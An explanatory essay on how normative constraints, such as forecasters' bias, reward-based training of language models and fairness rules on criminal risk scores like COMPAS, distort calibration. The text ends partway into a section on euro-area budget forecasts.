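# Normative constraints on predictive models and the loss of calibration

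## What calibration is and how a rule can disturb it

A predictive model outputs probabilities for what will happen or be observed, such as whether it rains tomorrow, whether a borrower defaults, or which word comes next in a text. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A normative constraint is a requirement on the model's outputs based on what ought to be the case or ought to be said, rather than on evidence about what is the case. There are often good reasons for such constraints, but they can move the probabilities away from the frequencies, and then anyone who relies on the probabilities acts on wrong numbers.

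### Forecasting rain and carrying an umbrella

A rain forecast gives the chance of rain. Whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet, so two people can accept the same 30% forecast and act differently without either being mistaken. The forecaster can leave that decision to them as long as it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

Rain forecasts on American television have not always been calibrated. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared weather-station records with 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell 5.5% of the time. In a passage of *The Signal and the Noise* reprinted by Econlib, the statistician Nate Silver writes that the channel overstated the risk on purpose, because viewers curse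 a forecaster who misses rain but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. A meteorologist at the channel told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist there, point to the software. The channel's forecasters edited the verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the percentages. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fitted the new words. The cutoff for a "dry" forecast was 29%, and the program seems to have treated all values below it as about the same. The two explanations are compatible. On either one, part of the 20% came from a view about what viewers should hear or how words should match numbers, and neither view is evidence about rain.

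The channel also avoided 50%. Eight days ahead, it forecast a 50% chance of precipitation only 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. Silver, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012), says that 50% looks indecisive, so commercial forecasters flip a coin and move to 60% or 40%. Coin flips cannot fully explain the pattern, because the channel forecast 40% only 1,255 times at that range, and its human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts so far ahead. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) confirmed the earlier results in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, using almost 13 million forecasts from three providers.

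A viewer who hates getting wet could have taken an umbrella at 5%. The channel made that choice for everybody by raising the number. A roofer who stops work whenever the forecast chance of rain passes 15% would have stopped on about seventeen dry days for every wet one.

### Measuring calibration

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the formal definition for a yes-or-no event. A model f is calibrated if, for every value s between 0 and 1,

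P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases in which its output is s, the event happens in a share s of them. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single forecast of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't, yet ten forecasts of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if the event happens in seven of them.

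Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–9% and 10–19%, and plot each bin's average stated probability against the frequency with which the event occurred. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them were between 40% and 49%, and rain followed eight of those (53%), so the bin's point lies above the diagonal, which means its forecasts were a little low.

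Expected calibration error boils the diagram down to one number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, write it as

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in the bin and N the total. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts made up 4,930 of its 17,338 same-day forecasts and missed by 14.5 percentage points, so that one bin adds about 0.041 to the total.

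*Calibrate* (2022) shows that the number and placement of the bins can drastically change both the diagram and the error computed from it. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, which suggests that nobody has found a perfect one. Checking only the overall average is a weaker test still. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that a model can be right on average and wrong at every predicted probability. The Weather Channel's seven-day forecasts gave an average 19.8% chance of rain, and rain fell on 21.2% of days. Yet on the diagram, the points for most individual percentages lay about halfway between the diagonal and a flat line at the average.

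Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Rain fell in about 21% of Bickel and Kim's forecast periods. A forecaster who said 21% every day would be "calibrated by construction", in the words of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, but wouldn't help anyone choose a dry day. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give rainy days higher probabilities than dry ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day received a higher probability than a randomly chosen dry one. Ties count as half, so the constant forecaster gets 0.5. Because only the order of the probabilities matters, halving them all leaves a model's AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right, differs from both. In that climate, someone who says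 "no rain" every day is right about 79% of the time.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) show in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a calibrated model can still be a poor one. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. The fault at issue here is miscalibration, which misleads anyone who takes a model's numbers at face value.

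### Scores that reward the true probability

Forecasters need a score that covers all of this and cannot be gamed. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability q, two such rules dominate practice, and for both of them lower is better:

- The Brier score is (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it does not.
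- The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong pays an infinite penalty.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. If they say so, they expect a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 65% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.2425. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for announcing 60% and 0.47 for announcing 65%. The best announcement under that rule is 100%, so plain distance is a bad way to score probabilities.

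The average Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is how far the event's frequency varies with the forecast. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this result to Murphy in 1973. A forecaster who always states the base rate has neither the penalty nor the credit. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts scored 0.095, while the base rate would have scored 0.148, so they were well worth having despite the bad 20%. Its eight-day forecasts scored 0.188, while the base rate would have scored 0.167, so viewers would have done better using the base rate every day.

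It takes two lines to see why log loss rewards the true probability. If the event has probability p, the expected loss from stating q is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

with slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the minimum is at q = p and nowhere else.

Suppose we add a penalty of λq to the log loss, where q is the model's stated probability of harm and p is the true probability. At q = p the log loss is flat but the penalty still rises with q, so moving q slightly below p lowers the total. With p = 0.3 and λ = 1, the total is lowest at q = 1 − √0.7, or about 16.3%, even though the evidence about harm hasn't changed. A hard cap has a similar effect. If no output may exceed 20% and the true probability is 30%, the output with the lowest expected log loss is 20%.

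Adding a term to the loss generally moves the model's answer away from the true probability, but there are exceptions. The cap has no effect when the true probability is already below 20%. Adding a second proper score is also harmless because a sum of proper scores is itself proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. And a model that starts with a bad estimate can end up closer to the truth if the penalty moves it in the right direction.

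In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its loss. Their example is a language model that is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on those questions to 60% would reduce its loss; with only two possible answers, the expected log loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. They argue that a base model, which is trained only to predict text, should already have made such easy improvements, and they find that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, adds other goals to the loss.

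### Reweighting by reward

One constraint of this kind has an exact formula. Developers often train language models to earn a reward r(x), which scores each output x, while penalising departures from the original model. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one p(x). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

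p′(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Each outcome's probability grows by a factor that depends on its reward. A small β lets the reward dominate.

Suppose a model correctly gives harm a 30% chance. An outcome without harm earns one unit of reward, a harmful outcome earns none, and β = 1. The weight on harm stays at 0.3 × e⁰ = 0.3, while the weight on no harm rises from 0.7 to 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.903. The weights sum to 2.203, so the model now puts the chance of harm at 0.3 / 2.203, or about 13.6%.

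The cost is easy to compute, because stating q when the truth is p adds exactly (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. Here that is 0.164², or about 0.027, on top of the 0.21 that even a perfect forecaster would pay. (Gneiting and Raftery's version of the score sums over both outcomes and would double these figures.) The damage grows as β shrinks:

| β | Stated chance of harm (true chance 30%) | Added Brier loss |
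|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.9% | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 20.6% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.060 |

As β approaches zero, so does the stated chance of harm. Korbak and colleagues call the general form of this effect "distribution collapse". Without the penalty for departing from the original model, all the probability goes to the outcomes with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

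The effect of the distortion on a decision depends on the decision rule, which turns a probability into a choice. Under the standard rule, given by Silva Filho and colleagues, a system intervenes when the probability of harm exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A system with the undistorted forecast of 30% blocks the action, while one with the distorted forecast of 13.6% allows it. Rewarding the model for harmlessness can therefore let through a harm that the undistorted forecast would have stopped.

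In this toy case the damage is reversible. The reward multiplied the odds of "no harm" by e, so anyone who knows the reward and β can divide the odds by e to recover the original 30%. If the reward is the same in every case, the ranking of cases also stays the same, so the loss of calibration leaves the AUROC unchanged. The damage is harder to reverse in real training, where rewards differ from one text to the next. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which derives the same formula, notes that many training algorithms only approximate the objective behind it.

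The figure of 13.6% is an error only if p′ is read as a forecast. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This suits their purpose of defining how a language model should behave. If x is a text the model might write, and 30% of its texts would be harmful, then lowering that to 13.6% is an improvement. But the reward contains no information about whether harm will occur in the world, so it gives no reason to lower a forecast of harm. The 2026 derivation accordingly uses the term "pseudo-likelihood".

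Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system with a strict rule that it must never curse. The rule gives texts with curses probability zero and leaves the relative proportions of all other texts unchanged. This is exactly conditioning, which means finding how likely each text is given that some statement is true, in this case "this text contains no curse".

Suppose drivers keep to a safety rule on half of all trips, and harm follows on 10% of those trips and 50% of the others. Overall, harm follows on 30% of trips. A model conditioned on the rule being kept outputs 10%, which is correct for trips on which the driver keeps the rule but too low for trips in general. An insurer who used that figure to set premiums for all trips would go broke, but the error would be in how the insurer used the output, not in the model.

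### Where a rule can enter

A rule can get into a predictive system at four places, and they call for different remedies.

1. The data or the target. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that white and black Americans who commit the same offence often face arrest at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that learns from arrest records takes in those enforcement choices, and it can be calibrated for arrests while it overstates how often minorities reoffend.
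2. The model's distribution. Charges, caps and rewards act here, and so did The Weather Channel's program for matching numbers to words.
3. The question asked. The user requests the chance of harm given that everybody follows the rule, as with the drivers.
4. The decision. The model estimates the risk as well as it can, and somebody then picks the level of risk that is acceptable. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe judges and lenders who work this way, releasing or funding the people whose estimated risk falls below a threshold.

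A reliability diagram shows when a rule has distorted the predicted distribution, because the stated probabilities no longer match the records, but it does not show when a rule has distorted the records themselves. The diagram for arrests, for example, can look perfect, and users will find the fault only if they ask what an arrest record measures. For a conditional question, the check has to use only the cases in which the condition held, and the user has to remember which question the prediction addresses.

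A rule that applies only to the decision does not change the predicted probability. People who become more worried about harm can lower the threshold from 20% to 5% without retraining the model, and people with different values can use the same forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues similarly note that a model needs calibrating only once, even if people later change how much each kind of error matters, whereas a decision rule tuned to a badly calibrated model must be retuned after every such change.

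### Rules of coherence

Rules of coherence require that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, and that no event be more likely than another event that includes it. Enforcing them differs from enforcing morals, manners or a view of what ought to happen, because a forecaster who breaks the rules of coherence does worse than they could have, whatever the outcome.

Predd and colleagues show this with two events, one contained in the other. Let the smaller be "more than an inch of rain tomorrow" and the larger "some rain tomorrow". One forecaster gives them 60% and 90%. A rival gives 95% and 55%, which is incoherent. These are their total Brier penalties:

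| What happens | Coherent (60%, 90%) | Incoherent (95%, 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than an inch | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Some rain, an inch or less | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No rain | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The rival does worse in every row. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any proper scoring rule of the kind they study, which adds up the scores for the separate events, every incoherent forecast is beaten in all possible circumstances by some coherent forecast. No coherent forecast is beaten in all possible circumstances. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that are not simple sums. The theorem shows only that a better coherent forecast exists, so a poorly chosen correction can still worsen the score, but a forecaster can find one that improves it without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

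A rule that harm ought to look unlikely has no such guarantee. Whether it helps or hurts depends on how often harm occurs. Coherence does not protect against it either. The reweighted forecast assigns 13.6% to harm and 86.4% to no harm, which sum to one, so it passes every test of coherence even though harm still occurs 30% of the time.

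## Criminal risk scores under fairness rules

American judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and, in some states, how long a sentence should be. A score is supposed to predict whether a defendant will offend again. A fairness rule adds another requirement, for example that the tool make mistakes equally often for black and white defendants. Such a rule is a normative constraint because the reason for it is justice, not evidence about what any defendant will do. Some fairness rules make the predictions worse, but not all do.

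### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, gives defendants scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Calling those defendants "flagged", its counts give these rates:

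| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR): share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

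ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculates how a gap in false positive rates can affect sentences. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate receive an average extra penalty equal to the fixed penalty times the gap. With a penalty of ten months, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Even after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, Chouldechova finds that a black non-reoffender's odds of being flagged are 1.72 times those of a white one.

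Northpointe replied that COMPAS meets a different standard, predictive parity, which requires that flagged defendants reoffend at the same rate in every group. The rates of 63% and 59% are close. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) concluded in a separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. Both sides calculated their figures correctly from the same counts.

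### How the base rate ties the errors together

Take a group in which a share p reoffends. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, so correct flags make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the non-reoffenders. The result is Chouldechova's identity:

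FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both.

- In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of all flags, so there are 150 wrong flags among 500 non-reoffenders. The false positive rate is 30%.
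- In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 210 of them. That leaves 90 wrong flags among 700 non-reoffenders, for a false positive rate of about 12.9%.

The gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates when both groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate. Nobody created it on purpose. ProPublica's counts necessarily fit the identity, which gives false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

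Changing the cutoff does not eliminate the disparity in error rates. Chouldechova finds it across the range of COMPAS cutoffs, and when ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

One option is to keep the PPV equal and lower the first group's false positive rate to 12.9%. The identity then requires a false negative rate of 70%, so the tool misses 350 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 150. Chouldechova finds nearly the same trade-off in the Broward County data, where matching the false positive rates in this way would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She thinks it may be preferable in some cases to equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ.

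### Predictive parity is weaker than calibration

People often use "predictive parity" and "calibration" interchangeably, and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) lists them as synonyms. But predictive parity applies only to everyone above a cutoff, taken together, while calibration applies to each score separately.

A score can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity. Suppose the tool flags everyone with a risk above 50%, and everyone it flags has a risk of either 60% or 80%. In one group, half of the flagged people are at 60% and half at 80%, so 70% of them reoffend. In another, three quarters are at 60% and one quarter at 80%, so 65% reoffend. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the positive predictive values differ.

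A risk tool can also satisfy predictive parity without being calibrated. If it assigns every flagged defendant a 90% chance of reoffending, and 70% of those flagged in each group reoffend, it has predictive parity, but its estimates for them are 20 percentage points too high.

Chouldechova's own definition of calibration falls between the two. It requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, but not that the score equal that rate. This suits COMPAS, whose scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, and she finds COMPAS approximately calibrated by this definition. A judge can read a score as a probability only if it meets the standard of full calibration within groups, which also requires the score to equal the reoffending rate.

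### Arrests are not offences

Even full calibration only means that the scores match the recorded outcomes. ProPublica, following Northpointe's guidance, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend.

Suppose two groups both reoffend at a rate of 40%, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and three quarters in the other. The recorded rates are then 20% and 30%. A model that is perfectly calibrated to the records will rate the second group as riskier even though both reoffend at the same rate. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) uses the example of unfair findings that minorities have broken parole to make the same point, that neither calibration nor equal error rates prevents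 a model from preserving a bias in the outcomes.

This objection also weakens ProPublica's argument. The false positive rates it reported depend on the same arrest records, so if the police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's file to 45.1%. With a corrected cutoff for screening dates, the rate was 36.2%. The mistake distorts predictive values and calibration because both depend directly on how many people in the file reoffended. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

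### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A score can also be unfair even when it is calibrated and the records behind it are accurate. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, a bank produces such a score by rating applicants on neighbourhood alone, and a court could do the same with defendants.

Suppose half of a group have clean records and reoffend at a rate of 10%, while the other half have long records and reoffend at a rate of 50%. A tool that does not use criminal records gives everybody a risk score of 30%, and 30% of them reoffend, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the court detains everyone who scores above 25%, it detains the whole group, including the half whose risk is only 10%. An official who wanted to discriminate could use detailed records for one group and the average for the other. A calibration check would not detect this, but comparing the AUROC within each group would,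 because a score that is the same for everybody has an AUROC of 0.5.

### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a score of z, a share z reoffend.
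2. Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. With equal base rates, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but identical scores would not help a judge distinguish between defendants.

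Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a proof that is short enough to follow here. Let μ be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of its non-reoffenders. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average score must equal its base rate:

μy + (1 − μ)x = μ, and therefore 1 − y = x(1 − μ)/μ.

Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. Calibration requires 1 − y = x in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 1 − y = 2.33x in a group with a base rate of 30%. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, if non-reoffenders average 0.3 in both groups, reoffenders average 0.7 in the first group but only 0.3 in the second. The score then does not distinguish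 reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the second group.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This result matters in practice because real tools never meet the conditions exactly. COMPAS is close to neither exception, since ProPublica found that it predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time, and the base rates in the file differ by 12 percentage points. Replacing the software with a human judge would not help, because the theorem covers any way of assigning risk scores. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation about which condition to give up.

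### Forcing the error rates to match

If a legislature decides that equal error rates matter most, developers can enforce the rule during training or by adjusting the finished model. Pleiss and colleagues tried both methods on COMPAS data. Both brought the error rates for black and white defendants together, but the scores lost calibration.

Suppose the rule requires a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in each group of 1,000 people, with the base rates from the earlier example.

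| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 of 500 | 210 of 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| Reoffending rate among the flagged | 78% | 60% |
| Reoffending rate among the unflagged | 27% | 14% |

If the tool gives every flagged defendant the same score, say 70%, that score is 8 points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second. A judge who learns this has good reason to consider the defendant's race when reading the score. Pleiss and colleagues rightly call this "highly undesirable", since the rule was supposed to make race matter less.

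The damage extends beyond these two methods. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* argues that training a model only to predict well does not conflict in principle with predictive parity, because such training aims to use everything the data reveal about the outcome, including whatever group membership would add. Any rule that is incompatible with predictive parity must therefore reduce accuracy.

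A fairness constraint need not worsen calibration for every group. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) tested FairDream, a method that pushes a model towards equal error rates. The method widened the calibration gap between women and men but brought the women's scores closer to the true frequencies.

Pleiss and colleagues also looked for a compromise that keeps calibration and equalises only one kind of error. The best available method randomly picks some members of the group with the lower error and replaces their individual forecasts with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative.

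Suppose non-reoffenders score 25% on average in a group with a 50% base rate and 15% in a group with a 30% base rate. To raise the 15% to 25%, the tool must withhold individual forecasts from two thirds of the second group. This helps no one in the first group. It also makes scores less accurate for reoffenders in the second group, who go from an average of 35 points below 100% to 58 points below. The average shortfall for reoffenders in the first group stays at 25 points.

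In the COMPAS data, even giving every white defendant their group's base rate as a score would have left white non-reoffenders with a lower average score than black non-reoffenders, so the two averages could not be equalized this way. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most useful change would be to improve the predictor for black defendants with more data or better features.

### Calibrated scores and equal errors together

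*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that calibration and equal error rates can sometimes be combined when base rates differ, which these earlier results had led many people to think was impossible. The paper requires the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no flag, produced by applying the same cutoff to everybody, to have equal error rates.

For example, the tool in the table above could give flagged defendants 78% in the first group and 60% in the second, instead of 70% in both, and give unflagged defendants 27% and 14%. All four numbers would then be calibrated. A court that applied a single cutoff of 50% would flag exactly the people flagged in the table, so the error rates would be equal as well.

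This contradicts neither earlier result, because Reich and Vijaykumar require weaker conditions. The PPVs are 78% and 60%, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity implies. The average score of non-reoffenders is about 37% in one group and 23% in the other, so Kleinberg and colleagues' second condition fails too.

They also show that success is possible if and only if there is a pair of error rates, achievable in both groups with the available data, at which the flagged members of each group reoffend at or above the cutoff rate and the unflagged members reoffend below it. In the example, any cutoff above 27% and up to 60% works. At 65%, the flagged members of the second group reoffend at too low a rate, so the tool would need a different pair of error rates. Better data make success easier by enlarging the set of achievable pairs.

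Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54. It eliminated the racial gap in error rates, and the reliability diagram showed that the new scores were still calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The lender approved applicants with at least about a 90% chance of paying, and the fairness rule required that creditworthy people with more and less education have the same chance of approval.

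| Method | Lender's loss | Creditworthy applicants approved (more / less educated) | Mean squared error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no fairness rule | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 0.072 |
| All data, equal approval and calibration | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 0.073 |
| Sensitive data removed, no fairness rule | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 0.077 |

The fairness rule slightly raised the lender's loss. Adding calibration did not raise it further, since a method that equalised approvals without calibration had the same loss of 0.532. Removing the sensitive data was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

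The method moves some people's scores at random, so two defendants with identical histories can get different scores. It also equalises errors only at one cutoff or within a chosen range of cutoffs, so a judge who uses a stricter cutoff than those covered loses the guarantee. Widening the range makes the condition harder to meet and the scores less accurate. A score can satisfy a fairness rule and stay calibrated, but it is then less informative than it could be.

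### The same estimator with a different threshold

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness does not require altering the risk score: "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." That preference can change how people use the estimate, for instance by leading them to set different thresholds for different groups.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) formalize the argument in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In their model, a college with a limited number of places predicts each applicant's success θ from all available information, including group membership. It multiplies θ by a weight ψ, which is larger for groups whose success it values more. The best policy is to admit applicants from the highest ψθ down until the places run out. If the last applicant admitted has ψθ = λ, each group has its own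 threshold for θ, equal to λ/ψ.

Suppose the college multiplies each applicant's predicted chance of success by a weight, 1.2 for disadvantaged applicants and 1 for everyone else, and fills its places at a cutoff of 0.6. It then admits disadvantaged applicants with at least a 50% predicted chance of success and others with at least 60%. The college could admit the same class by raising disadvantaged applicants' recorded predictions by a fifth and using one threshold. But then a student with a 50% chance of success would be recorded as having a 60% chance, and might miss out on tutoring meant for students below 55%. Separate thresholds avoid this problem because they leave the predictions unchanged.

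The same argument explains why a college that cares about equity should let the estimator use race. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues tested this with data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988. As Inside Higher Ed (2023) describes the simulation, they built rules for admitting students likely to earn high college grades, and only some of the rules used race. The race-aware rule admitted a more diverse class and fewer students who went on to get low grades. This happened because the same test score goes with different college grades for black and white students, and a race-blind model has to use one relationship for both.

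In a court, the estimator would likewise stay fixed while people argued about the threshold. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the standard decision rule, those ratios put the threshold between 28% and about 6%. A court that wanted equal false positive rates could set a higher threshold for the group with more false positives. Two defendants with the same 30% risk may then be treated differently because of their race. Many people will find that unacceptable, but they can see the difference in treatment, which an altered score would hide.

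Rambachan and colleagues argue that the result holds even when records are biased, because a planner who cares about equity will still want any signal the data contain about the outcome of interest, and can allow for the bias when interpreting it. In the example with unequal policing, a court that knew each group's catch rate could divide that group's arrest forecast by it and recover 40% for both groups, but real courts don't know these rates.

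They acknowledge that their argument also assumes everyone agrees on what to predict. They cite a health-care tool that predicted the cost of treating patients instead of how ill they were, which produced large racial disparities. No choice of threshold can resolve a disagreement about the target, and people have to settle it before they can ask whether the model is calibrated to that target.

### When the law closes the decision route

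Separate thresholds may also be illegal. Anti-discrimination law commonly prohibits disparate treatment, which Rambachan and colleagues describe as the direct use of protected characteristics to treat individuals differently. A different cutoff for each race fits that description well. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling concerned colleges, not criminal courts, but it undermines both the race-aware estimator and the race-specific threshold in the 2018 proposal. Reich and Vijaykumar's method would raise similar legal problems if the groups were races, because it processes each group's scores separately.

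Blinding the model to demographic information such as race is the obvious way to comply, but it also has drawbacks. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) retrained ranking models on resampled versions of the same data to see how much an applicant's rank depended on chance. Under any given policy, at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%. Removing race made the outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, reports a consensus that blinding alone does not prevent discriminatory effects, and warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect.

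When the law rules out a fairer decision rule, institutions face pressure to change the predictor instead. ACT's *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (2025) compares ordinary statistical models with "fairness-aware" ones that do not rely on race, and presents the comparison as a way for colleges to balance fairness and accuracy after the ruling. It also recommends using scores from the ACT test, which ACT sells. The fairness-aware models bring back the problem that the 2018 paper tried to avoid, because they again apply the fairness rule to the estimate.

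Courts still have options at the decision stage that treat every race alike. They can raise the threshold for everybody, which reduces false positives in both groups but misses more reoffenders. They can also change what a flag leads to. Chouldechova notes that the federal courts have a risk tool meant to improve supervision after conviction, where a high score can bring what may count as a benefit. A false positive there means someone gets help they did not need, while in a bail hearing it can mean jail.

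## Government budget forecasts under a deficit limit

Unlike fairness rules, which apply to the risk score itself, the euro area's deficit limit restricts government borrowing. Yet it appears to have distorted officials' forecasts of their own budgets. These forecasts are single numbers rather than probabilities, so economists can't check their calibration in the strict sense. They check for bias instead, because a good forecaster's errors should average about zero over many budgets.

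### How the limit came to depend on forecasts

Euro countries share a central bank but set their own budgets. The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued in 1990 that heavy borrowing by some members could make it harder to keep prices stable for all of them. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 therefore limited deficits to 3% of GDP and public debt to 60%, and the Stability and Growth Pact later set out how to enforce the limits.

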